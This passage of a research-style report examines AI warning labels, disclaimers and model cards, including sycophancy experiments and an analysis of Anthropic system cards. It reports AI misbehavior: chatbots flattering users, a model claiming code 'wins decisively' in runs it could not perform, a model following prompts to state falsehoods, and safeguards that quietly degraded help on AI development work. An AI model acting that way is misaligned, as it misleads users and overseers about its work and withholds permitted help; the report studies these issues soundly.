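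The reliability score did flag individual cases. In one, the melanoma score was 98 but the reliability score was only 11, a strong hint to be careful. But every group saw these scores, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. The main analysis also averaged each person's ratings over all 15 photographs, so a text that made people trust right predictions more and wrong ones less might not have changed the average.

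Each person saw one of five sets of 15 photographs, and the researchers conclude that the set mattered more than the introduction. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Much of this gap arises because the measure depends on how many photographs the AI got right, as well as on how much people trusted it. Someone who rated every prediction 80 would be exactly right if the AI got 12 of the 15 photographs right and 20 points off if it got nine right, even if they noticed nothing about the photographs. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

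### Is more specific better?

The next table shows which details each experiment varied.

| Kind of detail | Sycophancy labels | Health risk cards | Skin-cancer tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault | Varied | Varied, along with length, examples and time spent | Varied |
| The consequence | Varied | Not varied separately | Not varied |
| The domain | Not varied | Varied | Not varied |
| The individual case | Not marked | Not marked | Marked for everyone by the reliability score |
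| What to do | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |
| Outcomes | Ratings and intentions | Ratings | Ratings and estimates of accuracy |

More specific warnings sometimes lowered trust more. Naming sycophancy lowered it more than disclosing that the chatbot was AI, and warning of health-specific risks lowered it more than warning of general ones. But adding a consequence to the sycophancy label had little further effect, and describing the skin-cancer tool's technical limitation didn't lower trust at all.

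None of the experiments could show whether specific warnings help people tell good output from bad. The flattering chatbot took the user's side in every reply, the health study did not score its answers as right or wrong, and the skin study averaged its results over right and wrong predictions. None of the experiments varied the two most promising details, marking the individual case and saying what to do.

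Spearing and colleagues tested warnings in experiments with a misleading AI-written article that argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, some people read the article and then saw ChatGPT's own warning that it can make mistakes. Others read 174 words before the article on why AI produces biased or false statements. Neither text detectably reduced the article's influence on how people reasoned about taxes.

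For the second experiment, the researchers wrote a new article that contained invented experts and statistics. They lengthened the explanation to 301 words and added a warning about exactly those faults. Other people read the article and were then told in a 77-word correction that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading.

| Text | Reduction in the article's influence (Cohen's *d*) |
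|---|---|
| Explanation of AI's faults, before the article | 0.25 (p = .071) |
| Correction of this article, afterward | 0.36 (p = .008) |
| Both | About 0.63, estimated from the reported test results |

Only the correction worked reliably on its own, but its effect wasn't significantly larger than that of the explanation, so there isn't enough evidence to conclude that marking the case works better than naming the fault. People who received both texts were influenced less than people who received either one alone. The combined effect was about the sum of the two separate effects, so each text may have contributed something the other lacked. The correction also included some criticisms of trickle-down economics, so it gave people a better answer as well as marking a bad one.

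Most of the evidence for including instructions in a warning comes from other fields. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers finding that frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to respond. They point out that the right response to a chatbot warning is less obvious than the response to a smoking warning, which is to quit. One person who read their cards wanted the chatbot to print "CONSULT A REAL DOCTOR" in every risky case. The disclaimer that made people more selective on law-school questions told them to verify the advice, but no experiment here compared the same warning with and without an instruction.

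### A fault in every answer

Logically, a label warning of sycophancy also can't help users tell good answers from bad ones if the chatbot flatters everyone in every reply, because the warning applies equally to all its answers. At best, people will discount everything. Some users have had this problem without any label. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who felt that ChatGPT would validate any position, which made its feedback meaningless and left them unsure which answers to believe.

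The objection is weaker for faults that appear in only some answers. When Nahar and colleagues warned people about inaccurate "people, places, or facts", ratings fell for false answers but not for true ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that invented statements tend to occur near the limits of a model's knowledge, so a warning could at least make people more suspicious of certain kinds of content.

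Even with sycophancy, there is something to sort. Suppose a share *s* of a chatbot's replies are pure flattery, which always agrees with the user, and the rest are honest. An honest reply agrees with probability *r* if the user is right and *w* if the user is wrong. The strength of the evidence in an agreeing reply is then:

Value of agreement = [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*] ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *w*]

A value of 1 means that agreement provides no evidence. The table shows what happens to a user who starts out 50% sure of being right, if *r* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.4.

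| Share of replies that are flattery | Confidence after the chatbot agrees | Confidence after it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 53% | 40% |
| 90% | 51% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% | It never disagrees |

Sycophancy makes a chatbot's agreement less informative but not its disagreement, because flattery never leads it to disagree. A user who knows that a chatbot is sycophantic should therefore ignore its praise and take any criticism seriously. The sycophancy label implies only that users should ignore the praise. Participants in the labeling experiment couldn't have used the advice about criticism anyway, since the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the participants' side throughout.

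Ordinary chatbots sometimes disagree with users. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models often flattered the writer, siding with them in 51% of cases, but they did not in the other 49%.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They modeled a perfectly logical user who starts out undecided on a true-or-false question and discusses it with a chatbot for 100 rounds. When the user didn't know about sycophancy and every reply was flattery, the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer in half of the conversations.

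A second simulated user knew that the chatbot might flatter, but not how often. This user could work out the rate from how closely the replies followed the user's own messages, and became sure of the wrong answer much less often. Some extra risk remained when between 10% and 50% of replies were flattery, but above 50% the flattery became so obvious that the risk fell again. A constant fault is therefore the easiest to detect and discount, but the user then learns almost nothing about the question and stays close to 50% confidence.

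The problem persists even when users know about sycophancy, as the abstract of Chandra and colleagues emphasizes, but on a much smaller scale. The rules of probability limit the informed user's chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer to about 1%, averaged over all possible rates of flattery. One percent of a billion users would still be a serious number of people. True facts chosen to please also misled the informed user more easily than invented ones, because the selection was harder to detect.

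Real people are worse than the simulated user at noticing the pattern. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots, many participants noticed that the chatbots differed but attributed this to how they had phrased their requests. Noticing may not be enough either. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots and continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them.

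Warnings about another constant fault, bias, also failed. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which an AI suggested slanted phrases to people writing about public issues. Their opinions moved toward the AI's position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that in the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they started writing and others immediately afterward, but neither warning reduced the shift. In both experiments, most people who saw the slanted suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, so warned users may have looked for bias and found none.

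A better label might tell people how to get a less flattering answer. In *Ask don't tell*, a study from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found that models became more sycophantic as users sounded more certain. "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement. "I believe" also drew more than the third-person "the user believes". A label could therefore advise people to describe a dispute plainly and in the third person, without saying how sure they are. Nobody has tested such a label on users, but anyone who followed it would probably get a more honest answer, whereas a warning about flattery leaves people to work out how much of a flattering answer to believe.

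## When stating a limitation makes people rely more

Stating a limitation may make people rely on a system more, although developers usually do it to make people more careful. This may happen because the system's errors now seem excusable, because cases without a warning look safe, or because admitting a fault seems honest. The extra reliance helps if the AI's answers are more accurate than the ones people would otherwise have given.

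### Errors with an explanation

The evidence that an explanation can lead people to excuse errors comes from experiments on an older kind of automation. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed university students slides of army terrain and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. A simulated aid also gave an answer.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes three experiments with 219 students. An aid made either half or twice as many errors as participants had made in the first experiment. In some versions, a bar graph showed running error rates for the aid and the student.

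The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid and relied more on their own judgment, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

Suppose a student working alone is wrong on 20% of slides, and the student and the aid err independently. By the earlier formula for disagreements, an aid that is wrong on 10% of slides would be right in 69% of its disagreements with the student, and an aid that is wrong on 40% would be right in 27%. Siding with the aid more often would therefore help the student in the first case and hurt in the second.

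The explanation raised reliance in both cases because people can't infer how common errors are from the reason for them. "Shadows can look like people" applies equally to a tool that is wrong one time in ten and a tool that is wrong four times in ten. Masalonis found a hint of the same problem among air traffic controllers, who were more likely to report accepting a tool's judgments without question after learning about its weakness.

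### The implied truth effect

A warning on some items can also change what people think of the rest. When fact-checkers label some false headlines, readers may assume the unlabeled ones have passed a check, even though they may not have been checked. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Implied Truth Effect* that this can happen even if readers reason perfectly.

Suppose a share *p* of headlines are true, and fact-checkers check a share *q* of all headlines, never make mistakes, and label only the false ones. Then:

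Chance that an unlabeled headline is true = *p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)]

If half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers check 75% of all headlines and label only the false ones, an unlabeled headline has an 80% chance of being true. If they also label the true headlines they check, an unlabeled headline is one that nobody has checked, and its chance of being true returns to 50%.

In the first experiment, 5,271 American online workers rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 of them false. Some people saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Ratings of untagged headlines rose slightly, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

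The second experiment used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and another saw both those labels and "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines.

| Headline | Shared with no labels | Shared with "FALSE" labels only | Shared with both labels |
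|---|---|---|---|
| False, labeled | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabeled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabeled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, labeled | n/a | n/a | 46.0% |

People who saw only "FALSE" labels became more willing to share unlabeled headlines, including false ones. Adding "TRUE" labels removed this effect, as the model predicts. Answers to a follow-up question also fit the model. Of the people who saw only "FALSE" labels, 38.3% thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabeled headlines, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both labels.

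The "FALSE" labels still reduced people's willingness to share false headlines overall in this experiment, from 30% of the headlines without labels to about 21% with them. By the same figures, labeling less than about 32% of the false headlines would have increased sharing. Pennycook and colleagues note that the implied truth effect might be smaller if readers knew that most headlines go unchecked.

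The readers' inference was also reasonable. Of the 20 headlines without a "FALSE" label, 16 were true, so an unlabeled headline was more likely to be true than a headline in the group with no labels. The inference failed only for the four unlabeled false headlines.

A general warning doesn't single out any item, so it shouldn't make the others look approved, but it can make people doubt everything. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an experiment in which general warnings about misinformation also made true news seem less accurate.

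### Unmarked AI output

Nobody appears to have tested the implied truth effect directly on AI answers. A direct test would mark some wrong answers and measure whether people then accept more of the unmarked wrong ones. Cabrera and colleagues suspected that people relied more on the AI where no description appeared, but the difference in accuracy on those cases wasn't significant.

An experiment on labels for AI-made images comes closer. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge the claims in 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had AI-made images, and half of the claims in each set were false. Some people saw "AI-Generated" labels on images, and others saw none.

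Labeling AI-made images made people slightly better at rejecting false claims beside them. But people also became more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images (p = .002), as if they took the missing label as a sign that the claim was true. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones (sensitivity, d′) fell from 0.47 to 0.41.

This resembles implied truth, but the labels showed how an image was made, not whether anything in the post was wrong. Claims were equally likely to be false with either kind of image, so people had no good reason to trust the unlabeled posts more. If people had taken a missing label as approval, they should also have believed true claims beside human-made images more often, but the labels had no detectable effect on those claims.

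The problem could also occur within a single answer. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for highlighting the parts of an answer that a language model is unsure about, and warns that users may assume somebody has checked the rest. Some such methods ask a model the same question several times and look for inconsistencies. They miss errors that the model repeats every time, so its most confident fabrications would not be highlighted. This concern is reasonable, but the paper did not test it on users.

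People can even treat the absence of an AI prediction as advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians how they would treat patients described using details from 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment. The AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. For one group, the researchers replaced all the wrong scores and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you".

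The table shows what clinicians did about the conditions the researchers had selected for hiding.

| Outcome | No AI | Score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. The rate of missed treatments was two percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, and 13 points higher among the others, but this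 comparison was exploratory.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The experiment shows that a message about one limitation can affect decisions in ways its designers didn't intend, but it doesn't show whether clinicians trusted the remaining scores more, as the implied truth effect would predict.

### Disclaimers as a sign of honesty

The idea that a disclaimer makes an AI seem honest has the weakest support. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar collected 378 sets of ratings from 52 people, who read short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold type at the end, or in a banner at the top.

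Todkar concludes from written comments that some people took AI disclaimers as signs of honesty, which made the AI seem more trustworthy. One person, for example, said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence in the information.

The ratings don't support the conclusion. People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.23 for small type, 3.26 for the banner and 3.40 for bold type. But people who had seen no disclaimer gave an average rating of 3.12, so the scale evidently measured something else, perhaps a habit of choosing a number near the middle. The differences between the four averages weren't significant.

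The paper also doesn't report average trust with and without a disclaimer, the comparison needed to support its conclusion. In addition, the AI disclaimer described the text as "general information about AI systems", so readers may not have seen it as an AI stating its own limitations.

An interviewee in *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) reacted similarly to a different tool, which she found more responsible because it seemed to acknowledge that it could be wrong. But the tool also showed sources and let people double-check and compare results, so she may have valued these features more than the admission.

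Other experiments did not find this increase. Ibrahim and colleagues found that labels describing a chatbot as sycophantic lowered trust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. In the skin-cancer experiment by Ventura and colleagues, describing the tool's weakness had no clear effect of its own on trust. There is no good evidence that disclaimers raise reliance on average by seeming honest, though some people may well see them that way.

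### When extra reliance is warranted

Relying more on an AI in cases its warning doesn't cover is warranted if the AI is more accurate on them than the person is. Suppose an archivist uses an AI to read names in old parish registers, and its developer warns that it often misreads entries from before 1800. The archivist then trusts the AI more on later entries, overriding it on 10% of them instead of 30%.

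Working alone, the archivist reads 80% of the later names correctly, and the AI reads 95% correctly. If the archivist is equally likely to override right and wrong answers, the earlier formula for the gain from a statement gives, for 100 later entries:

Gain = 100 × (0.10 − 0.30) × (0.80 − 0.95) = +3

The archivist gets three more names right because the warning also told them, indirectly, where the AI was strong.

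Now suppose the AI also misreads faded ink, which the developer never noticed. Half of the later entries are faded. The AI reads 95% of the clear ones correctly but only 35% of the faded ones, or 65% overall:

Gain = 100 × (0.10 − 0.30) × (0.80 − 0.65) = −3

The archivist now gets three fewer names right. If the AI reads only 30% of the early entries correctly, it may still be safer to rely on for the later ones, but relying on it more there is justified only if it also reads them more accurately than the archivist does.

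An incomplete warning can still help. Suppose there are also 20 early entries, and the archivist can read 60% of them correctly. If the warning leads the archivist to override the AI on 90% of these entries instead of 30%, it adds 3.6 correct names. The total gain is 6.6 names if the list of weaknesses is complete, but only 0.6 if the list leaves out faded ink.

Real lists of an AI's weaknesses may be far from complete. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions covered nearly all of their simulated AI's errors, so people had good reason to trust it on cases the descriptions didn't cover. But Stringham and colleagues thought only one weakness in GPT-4o's mathematics was worth teaching, and it covered only 11% of the model's errors. If an AI is 90% accurate, and a warning covers 11% of its errors but marks two right answers for every wrong one, the unmarked answers are 90.8% accurate, so people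 would have almost no reason to trust them more than before.

Developers could reduce the risk by also stating where they have tested the AI and found it accurate, as the "TRUE" labels did for headlines. The archivist's tool might come with the note "Accurate on clear entries after 1800. Not tested on faded ink." Users would then know that a missing warning doesn't mean the AI passed a test.

The headline experiment suggests this could have a drawback. People who saw both labels were less willing to share unlabeled headlines, even true ones, than people who saw no labels. Users might likewise reject good AI answers on untested cases, but nobody appears to have measured how often that would happen.

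## Why model cards written for developers often fail end users

Developers can use a model card to state where an AI works well, where it fails and where nobody has tested it. But the format was designed mainly for people choosing a model or building something with it. A person deciding whether to accept a single answer needs different information, and usually has only a few seconds to find it.

### What a model card contains

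In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model they release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure can hide this disparity, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and conditions. They also wanted results for combinations of groups, since a model can do well on women overall and on darker-skinned people overall but badly on darker-skinned women.

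The table lists the nine sections they proposed, with invented entries for the tool that detects fake hotel reviews.

| Section | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, a text classifier, released in March. Send questions to the address below. |
| Intended use | Helping moderators check English hotel reviews. Not for restaurant reviews. |
| Factors | Length, punctuation and star rating may affect accuracy. |
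| Metrics | Accuracy, with a review labeled "deceptive" if its score is above 0.5. |
| Evaluation data | 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. |
| Training data | 20,000 reviews from three booking sites. |
| Quantitative analyses | 90% accurate overall, 20% on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. |
| Ethical considerations | A wrong "deceptive" label may remove a real guest's complaint. |
| Caveats and recommendations | Check very enthusiastic reviews by hand. |

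A moderator looking at one gushing review could use the 20% figure and the advice in the last row. Most of the other entries would help the booking site decide whether to adopt the tool.

Mitchell and colleagues named seven groups of model card readers, five of which build, adapt, compare or adopt models. The other two are policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use the card to understand the model or seek a remedy. The moderator doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

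### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is at least 210 pages long, more than 100 times the length Mitchell and colleagues intended. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organizations it has vetted.

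Much of the card concerns severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A chapter of about 40 pages covers capabilities, and another of 27 pages covers the model's welfare. Two passages, totaling about nine pages, deal mainly with false or misleading output. The table shows what an ordinary user could learn from the card about common errors.

| Error a user might meet | What Anthropic reports |
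|---|---|
| Wrong facts | A net score of 0.57 on a test without web search |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't | Less frequent than in earlier models |
| Misdescribing a file or an earlier message | Significantly less frequent than in earlier models |
| Flattery | Somewhat less than in earlier models |
| Leaving out important facts | Similar to recent models |
| Worse answers in some languages | "Output quality varies by language" |

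One of the most useful examples for an ordinary user is on page 130, in a passage about interpreting the model's internal activity. An early version of the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It then reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no tools to run code in that session. An amateur programmer would benefit from knowing that the AI may invent test results, but is unlikely to look for this in a chapter on alignment.

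### Models and products

Model cards describe models, but most people use products built on them. Anthropic tested honesty and factual accuracy on Mythos 5.1, which most people can't use. The results probably apply to most conversations with Fable 5.1, because it has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But Fable 5.1 also has classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests and can pass them to another model.

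When Anthropic tested the complete system, blocked cybersecurity requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers will block some harmless requests, so someone who asks an innocent question about computer security may get an answer from a model that isn't the card's main subject. Testing the complete system was good practice, and Anthropic reports that the fallback made behavior slightly worse in several respects. But the test was designed to find misconduct and didn't measure how often the complete system gets facts wrong.

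A model's behavior also depends on the system prompt, a set of instructions that many products include and users usually don't see. Users can't learn from a model card which instructions another company has added. In a test of honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked for false statements, such as the claim that the moon landing was fake. In its written reasoning, the model identified these claims as false but treated them as low-harm. On Anthropic's website, by contrast, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

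*Position* (2026), a paper on testing generative models for fairness, includes a sample card for a deployed product to address this gap. Such a card could at least describe the combination of model, settings and safeguards that the user encounters. The company that runs the product would have to write it, because the model's developer may not know how the product works.

### Benchmark scores and a user's own task

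In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask what 85% accuracy on the MMLU exam questions would mean to an everyday user. Many results in system cards are even harder to interpret than a plain percentage. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues suggest simpler summaries of how well a model is likely to perform.

Anthropic's score of 0.57 for factual accuracy comes from a test covering 41 topics. The model can answer each question or decline to answer, and the score is:

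Net score = share of questions answered correctly − share answered incorrectly

A model could score 0.57 by answering 57% of the questions correctly and declining the rest, or by answering every question and getting 21.5% of them wrong (0.785 − 0.215). The score alone doesn't show whether a user should expect no wrong answers or about one in five. A chart in the card shows right answers, wrong answers and refusals to answer separately, but doesn't break them down by the 41 topics, so someone with a question about tax law wouldn't know whether law is one of the model's weaker subjects.

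The results on flattery and false claims of finished work come from about 4,100 sessions in which another AI tried to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic says these scores are often hard to interpret in absolute terms, because they depend on the scenarios its testers chose, and are useful mainly for comparing models. A comparison helps a developer choose between two models, but a user reading an answer needs to know how often such answers are wrong. The comparison doesn't give that rate, since a model that invents details less often than its predecessor might do so in 1% of answers or in 10%.

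The card's information on languages is also split between distant pages, with the sentence about output quality on page 11 and the test results starting on page 199. A reader worried by that sentence would have to find the results and then work out how a multiple-choice test relates to, for example, a letter to a landlord.

### Limits without instructions

A model card can describe a weakness accurately but leave readers unsure what to do about it. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) examined 132 documents published with AI models and found both vague and specific descriptions of the models' limits.

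In one model card, Salesforce said it had "attempted to avoid bias and other ethical risks" by leaving demographic data out of the model. The card describes this precaution, but not whom the model might still treat unfairly or how to notice it. Leaving out a person's age, for example, doesn't help much if the model can infer it from the year they left school.

Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images, was much more specific. According to the card, the model may perform poorly in dark images and on objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden or cut off. These are behavior descriptions without accuracy percentages. A security guard could easily recognize a dark image, but would still have to work out what to do next, perhaps counting the people by eye or asking for better lighting.

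Mitchell and colleagues suggested including some instructions in model cards. One of their sample entries limits a model to black-and-white images and directs readers to another model for color ones. A developer who is still choosing a model can follow that advice, but an employee whose company has already installed the first model usually can't.

Anthropic's example of a model inventing test results includes no advice for users. The company comments that the behavior is consistent with earlier models and doesn't indicate a significant alignment problem, which addresses a safety researcher's concern. An amateur programmer would need advice such as "Run the code yourself before believing a claim that it works."

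### Documents users don't open

Anthropic publishes its system cards as separate PDF files, so a person using Claude has to leave the conversation to read one. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, had 319 pages and would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page.

That card disclosed that Anthropic had introduced safeguards that made Claude less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, and Willison (2026) shared it with his readers the day after the card appeared, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. As his title implies, affected users might not notice the restriction. The information was public, but a user who received a poor answer had no reason to look for an explanation in a 319-page document.

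Moving a whole model card into the product wouldn't solve the problem. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, people often spent less than five seconds on a short explanation beside an AI's prediction. A link to a system card would make it easier to find, but users would still have to search it for the relevant sentence.

### Changing versions

Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, 84 days after the card for Fable 5. It released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 69 days later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The September card still describes how Fable 5.1 performed in testing, and a company whose product uses that version may need it. But it could mislead someone who has moved to Fable 5.2 and doesn't know how the two versions differ.

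The change from June to September shows how this can happen. On the factual test, Mythos 5.1 had about the same net score as Mythos 5. But it declined to answer less often, and so gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The following numbers are invented to show the effect on a user who asks 100 questions:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 16 |
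| Declined to answer | 30 | 18 |
| Net score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of given answers that are right | 86% | 80% |

The net score stays the same, but the user sees 60% more wrong answers. Users who had learned that the older version usually declined questions it couldn't answer correctly would now rely on the AI too much. An old description can also cause under-reliance, as when users keep rereading every file because an earlier Claude model often misdescribed files.

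The card can also change. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic issued a corrected version with a list of changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists corrections that include charts that had named Mythos instead of Fable. Anthropic had also changed the safeguard that Willison wrote about, and it updated the description to say that affected requests now went to an Opus model. Listing the changes is good practice, but readers of the first version would learn of them only if they opened the card again.

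*Position* rates ordinary model cards as limited in tracking changes between versions. It proposes an alternative that would date each test and keep numbered sets of test questions, so that readers could compare versions fairly. Bhat and colleagues warn that documentation can stop matching a model as developers keep improving it. They built a tool that displays the card beside the developer's code and makes the card easier to update. They report that it encouraged better documentation habits in a laboratory study with 16 participants. The tool could keep a card current, but users would still need to know which version of the model they are using and how it differs from the last one.

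### What non-experts understand

The clearest evidence on how non-experts read model cards comes from interviews by Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) in *Interactive Model Cards*. The researchers used a real card for a sentiment analysis model, a version of the small language model DistilBERT that labels text as positive or negative.

In interviews, ten experts in fields such as AI ethics and language technology all doubted that an analyst without training in machine learning would understand the standard model card or know how to act on it. All ten also said the amount of text made it hard to skim. Three said terms such as "precision" and "recall" were difficult even for students in the field, and one reported that their students needed a cheat sheet.

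These were experts' guesses about other people, so the researchers then interviewed 20 analysts who used AI models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Each analyst explored the standard card while thinking aloud. Almost half couldn't correctly explain what the model did. The paper describes eight such people:

- Four thought that the model sorted text in some general way, but didn't know what labels it would give.
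- Two thought that both the original DistilBERT and the adapted version did sentiment analysis.
- One mistook the dataset for the model.
- One gave no answer.

Another three gave the right explanation but weren't confident in it. An analyst who doesn't know what a model does has little chance of understanding its limits.

Eight out of 20 is a rough estimate, and the true share among similar analysts could plausibly be from about 20% to 65%. The card was also unusually confusing, because readers had to combine information about the original model with information about the adapted one. But these readers knew more than most chatbot users. The paper lists 11 of the 20 as advanced or expert in machine learning or data science, despite their lack of formal training. They were also paid $125 for an hour that included reading the card, whereas one said that at work they would "lose patience after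 30-40 seconds".

The analysts then tried an interactive card that the researchers had designed based on the experts' comments. It began with a plain summary and showed technical details only on request. Readers could type their own sentences, see how the model labeled them, and check its accuracy on particular groups of examples. The card warned readers when a group was too small to give a reliable result. In the earlier interviews, one expert had first concluded that the model did well on a group and then noticed how few examples it contained.

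Of the 20 analysts, 18 found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. But everyone saw the standard card first and got a demonstration of only the interactive one. They also gave their opinions to the team that built it, which may have made them less critical. Participants said they would prefer the new card even without the interactive features, so a good summary and clearer wording may account for much of the improvement.

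The new design was less successful at explaining risks. Only four analysts said its examples on sensitive subjects could prompt a discussion of ethics. One analyst agreed that unintended uses mattered, but asked "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Two others worried that more guidance on ethics and safety could give people a false sense of security, much as a list of known weaknesses might make everything else look safe.

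Crisan and colleagues asked people what they understood and preferred. They didn't count how often people accepted the model's right and wrong labels, so their study can't show whether either card improved decisions. Everyone in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment read the introductory card, so its effect is also unknown. An experiment to measure a card's effect would give the card to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then compare how much helpful and unhelpful advice each group followed. It should also include a group that sees only the sentence from the card relevant to each case, to separate the value of the information from the difficulty of finding it.

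### Missing information

A clearer layout can't make up for important facts the developer left out. Bhat and colleagues turned the original model card proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 102 model cards and 30 other documents from GitHub. Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents.

Only 32% of the model cards described situations in which people should not use the model, and only 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical risks, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support what they wrote about ethics. More than a third (45 of 132) linked to an academic paper without summarizing its main points.

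These figures may make the cards look more informative than they are, because the researchers checked whether each kind of information was present, not whether it was correct or complete. They counted a card as describing suitable input even though it called its model only a Dutch language model and didn't specify whether the model worked on news, reviews or conversation.

Calling a document a model card didn't seem to improve it much. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, displays each model's description under the label "Model Card", but these descriptions were about as informative as GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards. The most popular models had no better documentation than less popular ones. Cards from companies and from GitHub projects that had chosen the format themselves were more complete, but the reason may be that their developers already cared about documentation,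 rather than the format.

Bhat and colleagues collected these documents by 2022, so the percentages don't describe the system cards that large companies publish now. In a system card as long as Anthropic's, the information users need is more likely to be present but hard to find, or in a form they can't apply.

### Help through other readers

A defender of model cards could reply that most users never need to read them. People benefit from crash tests without reading the reports, because journalists compare cars, regulators ban dangerous ones and manufacturers want good results. Model cards might similarly help users by informing auditors, journalists, buyers and the designers who write a product's on-screen text.

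Several of these readers already exist. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the companies' reporting was, rather than to test the models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the next system card, appeared two days after the model's release and concentrated on what was new. Willison's post also saved his readers from searching through 319 pages.

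Buyers can also use model cards. Crisan and colleagues interviewed 20 analysts, and 18 described, without being asked, how the interactive card would help them share information with colleagues or clients. One said it would help with the many approvals needed to introduce a machine-learning tool. Another would have used cards to rule out unsuitable models. If a hospital rejects an unreliable tool because of its card, patients benefit without seeing it.

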